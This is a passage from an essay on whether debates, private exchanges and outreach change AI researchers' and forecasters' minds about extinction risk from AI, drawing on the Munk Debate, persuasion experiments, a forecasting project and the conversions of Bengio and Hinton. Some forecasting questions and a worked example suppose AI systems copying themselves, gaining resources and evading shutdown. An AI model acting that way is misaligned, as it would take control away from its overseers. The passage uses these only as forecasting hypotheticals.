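To measure how the Munk Debate affected its audience's views, the organisers would have needed to match each person's second vote to their first and report how many people didn't answer. This would have separated real changes of mind from differences in who replied, and shown how many people moved in each direction.

Asking attendees for the probability of extinction would also capture changes in opinion that a vote on the motion can miss. Someone who enters the hall thinking extinction has a 40% chance and leaves thinking it has a 5% chance may vote for the motion both times.

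A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested polling people again a week or a month after a debate to find out how much it had affected them. Because news about AI could also change opinions over a month, some ticket holders would ideally be picked at random to answer the questions without seeing the debate. A useful follow-up would also ask researchers what they had read or worked on since the debate. The Toronto audience bought tickets to a public event, and the results don't show how many of them did AI research or followed LeCun's work.

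### Answering a skeptic or staying away

Hanson's advice to avoid debates assumes that the skeptic's case will then go unheard, but a famous researcher can often still make it in interviews. In 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied a similar choice in six online experiments with 1,773 participants. They wanted to know whether scientists should respond when people publicly deny well-established science, or whether taking part in the discussion only makes things worse.

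Participants first heard or read an interview with a science denier, about vaccination in five of the experiments and climate change in one. They were then randomly assigned to get either no reply or a reply from an advocate for science, who gave the facts ("topic rebuttal"), exposed a misleading method of argument ("technique rebuttal"), or did both. For example, if the denier demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe, the advocate might describe its safety record, or point out that no medical product can meet that standard. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after.

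The effect sizes below are in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Effect on attitude | Effect on intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Advocate present, compared with absent | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 | 0.31 |
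| Both rebuttals, compared with one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Either kind of rebuttal helped, and the experiments gave no clear evidence that using both was better than using one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, participants generally ended up less favourable to the science than they began, even when an advocate had replied. Schmid and Betsch advise advocates to take part unless refusing would get the event cancelled.

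The experiments apply only partly to LeCun, because AI risk isn't settled science. They started from a question with a known answer and counted any movement away from it as damage, but nobody can score the Toronto audience that way. LeCun and Mitchell are also leading experts in the subject, and a "technique rebuttal" that treated them like people who deny the evidence on vaccines would be unfair and unconvincing. Mitchell saw herself as defending science. According to Video Highlight, she compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines over unfounded fears.

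*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) raises the same difficulty. It describes how the media create a "false balance" by giving deniers and the scientific consensus equal treatment. In Toronto, however, two Turing Award winners took opposite sides, which is evidence that the experts do disagree, so equal time was reasonable.

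The narrower finding that a speaker moves an audience more when nobody answers probably does carry over. It doesn't depend on who is right, so it applies equally to a skeptic deciding whether to answer Bengio. If LeCun is going to address an audience anyway, someone who disagrees with him has good reason to be there. If the event would happen only because they accepted the invitation, Hanson's advice may be better, at least where their own view is already popular. But the experiments measured opinions immediately after short exchanges, so they don't show how long the benefit of an answer lasts.

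### Disagreement over the lesson

Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and blamed the result mainly on presentation. He thought their arguments were hard for newcomers to follow, while Mitchell relied on familiar ideas, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology. He also suspected that her complete dismissal of the risk made LeCun look moderate by comparison. He advised future debaters to answer the familiar ideas directly and to pair someone like Bengio with a more extreme ally, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk.

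Others who shared the worry disagreed with parts of this. One thought Yudkowsky would be a terrible choice and suggested Russell. Another noticed that when Mitchell said a superintelligent machine would understand what people wanted, the other side missed the chance to reply that it might understand perfectly well and not care. Zhang and colleagues found this sort of direct engagement more often among winners.

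But these explanations may describe something that didn't happen. The official result could have occurred if both sides were equally persuasive, or if replies to an email were uneven. Von Wendt wrote when the swing appeared to be 6 points, before the organisers published the corrected figures, and he recognised that the difference might be random.

Steven Byrnes, also on the worried side, thought the two teams had talked past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit there was a risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city. An outsider sees that fires rarely spread and thinks they aren't much of a problem, while the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, thinks about them constantly.

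Byrnes also noticed that the speakers spent a lot of time on timelines and language models, though neither was part of the motion. He criticised his own side for this, because Bengio came close to implying that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. All four speakers also drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Mitchell's argument that focusing on extinction distracts from present harms was about priorities, which is another separate question.

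This makes the vote even harder to interpret. An audience member who became convinced during the debate that disinformation deserves more attention, or that regulation would hurt open research, might have voted against the motion without changing their estimate of the risk.

Skeptical viewers also criticized the debate. One self-described "AI doom skeptic" found the live format "not particularly useful in truth-finding" and thought both sides had stayed at an introductory level. This viewer disliked Tegmark's repeated demands for probabilities, but judged Bengio the best of the four because he was open about his uncertainty and concentrated on people misusing AI. In *Munk Debate on AI (Commentary)*, an episode of their podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the panelists' arguments largely speculative.

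A commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still moved toward Bengio, mostly because the skeptics said nothing the commenter hadn't heard before. Von Wendt remained as worried as before but came away with a better opinion of LeCun. Von Wendt's change would not show up in a vote for or against the motion, and the commenter's might well not either.

### Debates staged for onlookers

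Some organisers say that debates are for the audience. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared US, often asked people about their votes after a debate. Many whose votes had not changed told him they were "surprised to find the arguments on the other side intellectually respectable". Rosenkranz told Open to Debate that he counted this as a victory.

Since the Munk Debate, Liron Shapira has taken a more partisan approach with *Doom Debates*, a show where Shapira argues with guests about whether AI will cause human extinction. Its stated aims are to make more people aware of that danger and to encourage better debate about it, and an episode can serve both without changing the guest's mind.

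Other organisers doubted that debate was the right format. Six days after the Munk event, a Toronto group held an "undebate" on whether AI would transform society or was overhyped. The listing, Now Playing Toronto's *Our First Public Undebate* (2023), asked what was wrong with debate and noted that people often propose it as a cure for polarization.

For people worried about extinction, the most realistic aim may be Rosenkranz's kind of victory, winning respect for the argument, since someone who respects it is easier to talk to later and to interest in a research problem. One forum commenter thought this was the Munk Debate's main value, because it helped make extinction a normal subject for public argument. The skeptics could gain in the same way if worried viewers came to respect their reasons, as von Wendt came to respect LeCun. The Toronto vote didn't measure this respect, because the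 audience voted only on whether the motion was true.

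## A private exchange between skeptics and worried forecasters

The Facebook thread and the Munk Debate both took place in public, where anyone who conceded a point would have done so in front of colleagues. Public commitment is an obvious explanation for why the skeptics didn't change their minds. If it is the main one, skeptics with little public position to defend should be easier to persuade in private. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a project that comes close to testing this.

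### Experiments and models of commitment

In the classic experiment, reported in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but on 24 of 36 trials each student was first led to believe that three other people had all picked the same wrong line. The wrong answers came from accomplices in the room or, for students behind partitions, from lights that the experimenters controlled.

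Some students wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had chosen. One group signed the sheet and handed it in, while another left it unsigned and threw it away. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, students went along with the wrong answer.

| Commitment beforehand | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Unsigned sheet, thrown away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
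| Signed sheet, handed in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing an answer down made students much less likely to abandon it, but signing it made no further difference. In another version, students wrote each answer on an erasable pad and wiped it away, knowing that nobody else would see it. This also reduced errors, though by less than a signed sheet did. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with unsigned sheets had felt as if their answers were public. The experiment suggests that people hold on to opinions even when nobody else knows about them, but more firmly when others do.

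The students who stuck to their answers were also right, so commitment can protect a correct judgment from a mistaken majority.

In a 1996 paper, the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole modelled how reputation affects a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager overreacts to new information to seem perceptive. Later, the manager sticks with old decisions despite privately knowing that new information counts against them, because a reversal would reveal that the earlier judgment was poor. A skeptic in the same position might say something quite different in private from what they say in public.

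A private dinner once brought the two sides together, although the skeptics were the ones trying to persuade. In November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited Elon Musk to his home, as Metz (2018) recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. LeCun and others from Facebook tried to convince Musk that he was wrong about AI. According to LeCun, Musk replied, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Less than three years later, Zuckerberg and Musk were criticizing each other's views in public. But Musk had already declared that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so he had a public position to protect even in private, and one evening was very little time to change his mind.

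### Eight weeks of paid argument

The institute's project gave participants much more time. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, discussed extinction with specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged deeply enough with the arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people.

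Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants for the exchange reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given careful reasons. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

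The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, through April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative.

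The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
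| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Each median moved toward the other group by a fifth of its starting value, which left a gap of almost 20 percentage points. The skeptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The most worried skeptic's final estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the other group.

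Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments seem to explain little of this. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six cited this attention as their reason. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the remaining disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though some complained that its members had misunderstood them.

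### Questions that would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 from which they would learn the most about the risk by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened.

A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the estimate. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues defined the value of learning whether *C* happens as

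P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) measures how far a new probability *a* is from the old one, *b*. They then compared this with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Their estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Resolving this crux would be only about 2% as informative as learning the outcome itself, yet it would have been among the better cruxes for the worried group.

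The table shows the median answers for four of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
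| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but the same estimate wouldn't change if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trusted would have found good new evidence, rather than planning to copy their peers. This gives some support to the hope that a converted skeptic would lead others to change their minds, at least among people who already trust that skeptic's judgment.

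The best question for reducing disagreement was the evaluators' question of whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find this combination of abilities. For one typical pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of that change would come from the worried participant becoming slightly less worried if the abilities didn't appear.

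People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The worried participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some then lowered those estimates because governments were taking notice. The group also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if a series of worsening AI disasters occurred. Their median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour, which was lower than their original estimate. This is a problem for double-crux, which relies on people knowing what would persuade them.

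### Disagreement about when

The groups were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. These are the median estimates for when AI would first cause one of them. Because they are medians, they don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Period | Skeptics | Worried |
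|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic didn't expect this until 2450. Skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

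The groups also started from different assumptions about what needs explaining. One worried participant observed that skeptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and then multiply the probabilities, while the worried group tended to list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, although none of the individual probabilities looks extreme.

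An argument about any one step would hardly change either total. The groups also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. The worried participants thought past technologies were a poor guide to something so new.

### How much reputation explains

None of the skeptics was a celebrity, and Rosenberg and colleagues gave all the participants aliases. The skeptics had far less to lose by changing their minds than LeCun would, yet their views barely changed after a typical 80 hours of work. This suggests that differing background beliefs matter as well as reputation. LeCun might hold similar beliefs about how technology develops, and a private conversation wouldn't change them.

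The project can't show how much fame adds, because no famous skeptics went through the same eight weeks. Its skeptics were also already committed to some degree, since they had written down their forecasts and reasons in 2022 and the organisers then invited them to join a group of skeptics. In the 1955 experiment, writing an answer on a sheet of paper that they then threw away was enough to make students stick to it.

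The selection of participants also made changes of mind less likely. The organisers looked for people who still disagreed strongly after the tournament, so anyone it had persuaded would not have qualified as a skeptic. These skeptics had already heard many of the arguments, so they may have learned little. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. We would therefore expect confident people who reason well to change their estimates only slightly, whether or not they are right.

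Eleven skeptics is also a very small sample. None joined the worried side, but even if each had a 24% chance of doing so, there would be about a 5% chance that none would. In the earlier break-even comparison, which used invented figures, a famous skeptic was worth pursuing if the chance of success was above 6%. The project's results therefore don't rule out that such an effort would be worthwhile.

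Two months is much longer than a debate but short compared with the years people usually take to change their view of the world. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether more time, or meeting in person, would have worked better. They call their evidence that poor engagement isn't to blame "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, given that there were 22 participants.

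The skeptics in the project also started closer to the worried forecasters than some famous skeptics do. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The median skeptic's estimate of 0.1% was about 10,000 times Ng's figure for extinction. If people this open to the subject hardly changed their estimates, Ng seems unlikely to be easier to persuade, though he has never taken part in a similar project.

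### How the forecasts have held up

Most of the questions about 2030 are still open, but there has already been news on the one about famous mathematical problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The skeptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the worried group had, though neither group expected it. Both had also said it would do little to change their view of the risk.

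Other forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

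Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in showing that progress was fast, but he also found that his own forecasts had underestimated it.

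Forecasts from the 2022 tournament had the same problem. Superforecasters thought AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts said 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. LeCun made a similar mistake in January 2016 when, according to Metz, he said it was unlikely that anyone had built a machine that could beat a professional at the board game Go. DeepMind unveiled one two weeks later.

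These errors were about capabilities, so they are only partly relevant to the risk of extinction. They weaken the skeptics' argument that dangerous AI is unlikely to arrive this century. If progress is faster than the skeptics assumed, some of the 12% they assigned to bad outcomes between 2100 and 2200 may belong before 2100. But a mathematics result provides little evidence about their other arguments, which were that killing everyone is very hard, that AI may have no reason to do it, and that people would respond to early signs of danger.

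Nobody can yet score the estimates of existential risk, because humanity being alive in 2026 is compatible with both a 0.12% and a 20% risk by 2100. A good record on shorter-term questions may not show whose estimates are better, since most research on forecasting skill covers events no more than two years ahead. The evaluators' question about replication and shutdown runs until the end of 2030, and a positive answer would raise the median skeptic's estimate to only 1%.

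## How Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton changed their minds

The skeptics in the forecasting project barely changed their minds. That same spring, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most famous researchers in AI, announced that they had come to fear the technology they had spent their careers building. Nobody had set up an exchange to persuade them. People who favour outreach to famous researchers often cite Bengio and Hinton, so it matters how much outreach contributed to their change of mind.

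### Bengio's account

The most detailed record is Bengio's August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The BBC had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied saying this and wanted to explain what he had meant.

Bengio understood the argument about extinction long before he acted on it. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of a machine with the wrong objective. The book made him more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and carried on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way". This fits his part in the Facebook thread that year, when he mediated and said it was not too early to start work on safety. He was glad that other people were studying it.

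He gives several reasons for not acting, all of which were common among AI researchers at the time and depended on human-level AI being distant. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. Future systems would probably work so differently from current ones that it was hard to design safety measures for them yet.

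When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. The system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 reasoned better still, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

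Bengio's own research gave him another reason to take this seriously. He had argued in his papers that such systems lacked something they needed for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If larger models were already getting better at this reasoning, and his method might provide what was still missing, his old estimate no longer made sense. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. Colleagues who had seen the same chatbot but hadn't worked on that method had less reason to change their estimates so sharply.

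In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Accepting this was painful because it meant questioning the value of his own work. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb. He had a 20-month-old grandchild, and he wrote that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

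In later interviews, Bengio gave emotion a larger role. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026) describes the turning point as more emotional than intellectual, with Bengio wondering whether his grandchild would have a life in 20 years. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he blamed his earlier attitude on "motivated cognition", the habit of avoiding thoughts that threaten one's self-image. These accounts are compatible but stress different causes, and people's memories of why they changed their minds aren't very reliable.

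### Hinton's account

Hinton's explanations from May 2023 are mostly about how machines learn. For about 50 years he had assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he gave three reasons for thinking that digital systems might already learn better than brains do:

- A Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of whether a system understood anything.
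- Chatbots had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person, but only about 1 trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain. On those rough figures, they stored at least 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.
- Many copies of one model can learn from different data and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that they could exchange trillions of bits a second, while people manage hundreds by talking.

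All three concern what machines can do, and none is an argument about alignment. Hinton mentions no book or conversation that persuaded him. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI will become more intelligent than people, then asked how humanity would survive that. Explaining why he expected trouble, he told Lazarus, of The Spectator, that he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and that mothers are wired to respond to a baby's crying.

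Hinton left Google so that he could talk about safety without considering the effect on its business. Concern for an employer's business, as well as for reputation, can therefore keep a famous researcher quiet. In June 2026, he still put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026).

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". If so, neither converted the other. Their conclusions weren't entirely independent, since both men had worked in the same field for decades and were reacting to the same few systems. Bengio's essay draws on a talk Hinton gave that May about the advantages of digital hardware, so Hinton influenced how Bengio later explained the danger.

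### Krueger's decade of argument

David Krueger, a member of Bengio's research group, had tried to persuade him years before ChatGPT. Krueger had discovered modern neural networks in late 2012 through Hinton's Coursera course. In an afternoon, he went from thinking human-level AI was a century away to thinking it might take a couple of decades. He tells the story in his newsletter, The Real AI.

Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He was already worried about extinction and wanted to know what the experts thought. He thought they might have good reasons not to worry, look forward to AI replacing humanity, or never have considered the question. He found that most had never considered it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked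 at him as if he were crazy.

The subject became harder to ignore in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably wipe them out. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio played down the danger on Radio Canada. He then shared the broadcast on the group's mailing list, along with an article criticizing an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks.

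Krueger replied at once that he mostly agreed with the alarmists. He quoted the instrumental convergence argument from the research agenda that accompanied the letter. Russell would put the same argument to LeCun in 2019. The discussion had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger and Bengio also argued in person, where Bengio objected that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

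Bengio's position softened. Krueger remembers that by about 2016, Bengio considered the concern valid but not urgent, and thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it.

Krueger told Canada's Parliament that for most of his career, extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. He raised it whenever he could, and at first almost everyone he spoke to mocked him. In April 2023, he was still asking why so many researchers dismissed the danger. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalled that the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about AI killing everyone.

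The statement that Krueger had initiated came out the following month. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories, followed by hundreds of other researchers.

### Can a student persuade a supervisor?

Neither Bengio nor his student Krueger says that Krueger changed Bengio's mind. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview from autumn 2023, Bengio brought up Krueger unprompted. He remembered Krueger as very concerned about AI safety, but said "I didn't really pay too much attention to this" because the danger seemed so far away. Bengio thanked Krueger and 14 other people in an August 2023 essay, which shows that the two were in touch by then, but not that Krueger had changed his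 mind.

The sources support the smaller claim that Bengio heard the argument about shutdown years before he read Russell's book, from someone who understood neural networks and would answer him 21 times. A researcher's student gets many such chances with little extra effort because they already work together, while an outsider might get one dinner, as Musk's hosts did.

Students also depend on their supervisors for references and jobs. Krueger kept quiet at first while he settled in, and he could later disagree in front of the whole group without having to leave the field. A student with a less tolerant supervisor might reasonably say nothing. To find out whether students usually influence their supervisors at all, one would need to compare supervisors who happened to take on a worried student before 2022 with similar supervisors who didn't.

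### Argument or evidence

Speaking to Obsolete, Bengio described his change of mind as "one plus one equals two". Russell's book had begun to convince him that advanced AI was hard to control, and the new language models convinced him that there might be little time to learn how.

Let *t* be the chance that superhuman AI arrives within 20 years and *c* the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The risk over that period is then *t* × *c*. The invented values below show how the two combine.

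| | AI seems distant (*t* = 2%) | AI seems close (*t* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control seems easy (*c* = 1%) | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Control seems hard (*c* = 20%) | 0.4% | 12% |

Someone who accepts the argument about control while AI seems distant raises their estimate from 0.02% to 0.4%, which may not be enough to make them change careers. If new evidence then makes AI seem close, their estimate rises to 12%. Without the argument, the same evidence would have raised it only to 0.6%. The same argument therefore adds 30 times as many percentage points when AI seems close as when it seems distant.

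If this describes Bengio, then in 2020 anyone assessing the outreach to him would have wrongly called it a failure. It also means there is no single way to divide the change between argument and evidence, because the effect of each depends on the other.

But the evidence alone may have been enough. Once a researcher believes that machines will soon surpass people, the danger may be obvious, or at least easy to read about. Hinton's account fits this explanation better than the first. Bengio's partly fits too, since he did much of his reading on safety after ChatGPT appeared. His earlier exposure might have saved him only a few weeks.

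Comparing researchers who revised their timelines by the same amount in early 2023 would help separate the explanations. If earlier arguments prepare people to respond to evidence, researchers who had already encountered those arguments should have become worried more often, or sooner, than those who hadn't. If evidence is enough by itself, the two groups should not differ. People who choose to read a book like Russell's may already be inclined to agree with it, so the best test would use readings that a course had assigned to only some students. The researchers' views would also need to have been recorded before ChatGPT's release, because people who have changed their minds may misremember what they used to think.

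The timing suggests that AI progress triggered both men's change of mind. Argument had softened Bengio's opinion over about eight years without changing his research, but he signed the pause letter within four months of ChatGPT's release. Argument probably contributed to his change of mind, while Hinton's statements give no sign that it influenced him. Argument and evidence together are not always enough, since LeCun had heard Russell's case and seen the same systems but remained unconcerned.

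This makes early outreach conversations look more useful than their immediate results suggest. It also makes the months after a surprising advance a good time to approach someone again.

### How often this happens

Bengio and Hinton are well known as converts because they changed their minds, so their cases don't show how often famous researchers do. If people had tried to persuade 33 or fewer researchers, two converts would exceed the 6% threshold from the invented break-even example. If they had tried to persuade 100, the rate would be 2%. These rates assume that outreach caused both changes, which the evidence doesn't support.

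The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a misleading sample for estimating how often skeptics change their minds. Two of the three did, but people usually pick this group to contrast those two with the one who didn't. A fair estimate would start with a list of everyone who had publicly dismissed the risk by, say, 2020, and record what each thinks now.

Bengio was also less entrenched than LeCun or Ng. He had dismissed the danger on the radio, but by 2019 he was calling for work on safety. When he changed his mind in 2023, he could say that he had underestimated how soon the problem would matter, without having to take back years of ridicule. His case suggests that a skeptic may find it easier to reverse a position in stages, but it is weak evidence about someone who has defended the same position throughout.

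### What the two changes achieved

The most visible results were signatures, including Bengio's on the letter asking for a six-month pause. He said in a TED talk that 30,000 people had joined him, and that "nobody paused". Hinton hadn't signed the letter. He told PBS that a pause was completely unrealistic because AI would be so useful in medicine and other fields, and he wanted spending on control to match spending on development. Someone who comes to worry about extinction may still reject the policies favored by others who share that worry.

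The extinction statement was less demanding and attracted more powerful supporters, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories. It also seems to have made the subject more respectable, since nobody laughed when extinction next came up at the White House. But signatories did not commit to any particular action, and companies could sign it while continuing to build more capable systems.

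Bengio's fame also brought him influence over policy. He testified before the US Senate in 2023, and that November he took charge of the first "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, which was meant to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Krueger, who had been worried all along, spent six months helping set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute before leaving in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

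The clearest change is in Bengio's own research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals of its own. It could help to check the behaviour of other AI systems. Goldman reports that the work has made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin", though he admits that few others who focus on catastrophic risk share his confidence. Even if the method fails, his move into safety research is a stronger result than signing a statement.

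It is harder to tell how many other researchers became willing to speak. Krueger called 2023 a "watershed moment" and said he had seen more colleagues grow concerned over time. Bengio guessed, laughing, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to extinction had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He thought most of them were still uncomfortable with the question.

Obsolete also cites a large 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave even odds of artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, by 2047. The median respondent put the chance of such AI causing an existential catastrophe at 5% or more. The 2047 date was 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings from Bengio and Hinton all arrived between the two surveys, so the change can't show whether researchers were following their famous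 colleagues or reacting to the same systems.

Ng, at least, didn't follow. A week after the statement, he published a letter to his readers titled "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!", in which he said that scientists he really respected had signed the statement, but their signatures hadn't persuaded him.

### Converts as messengers

A convert might persuade people better than someone who has always held the view. Admitting a mistake is hard, so an audience may trust a person who does it. The story of how the person changed might also make the arguments seem stronger. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that compared these explanations.

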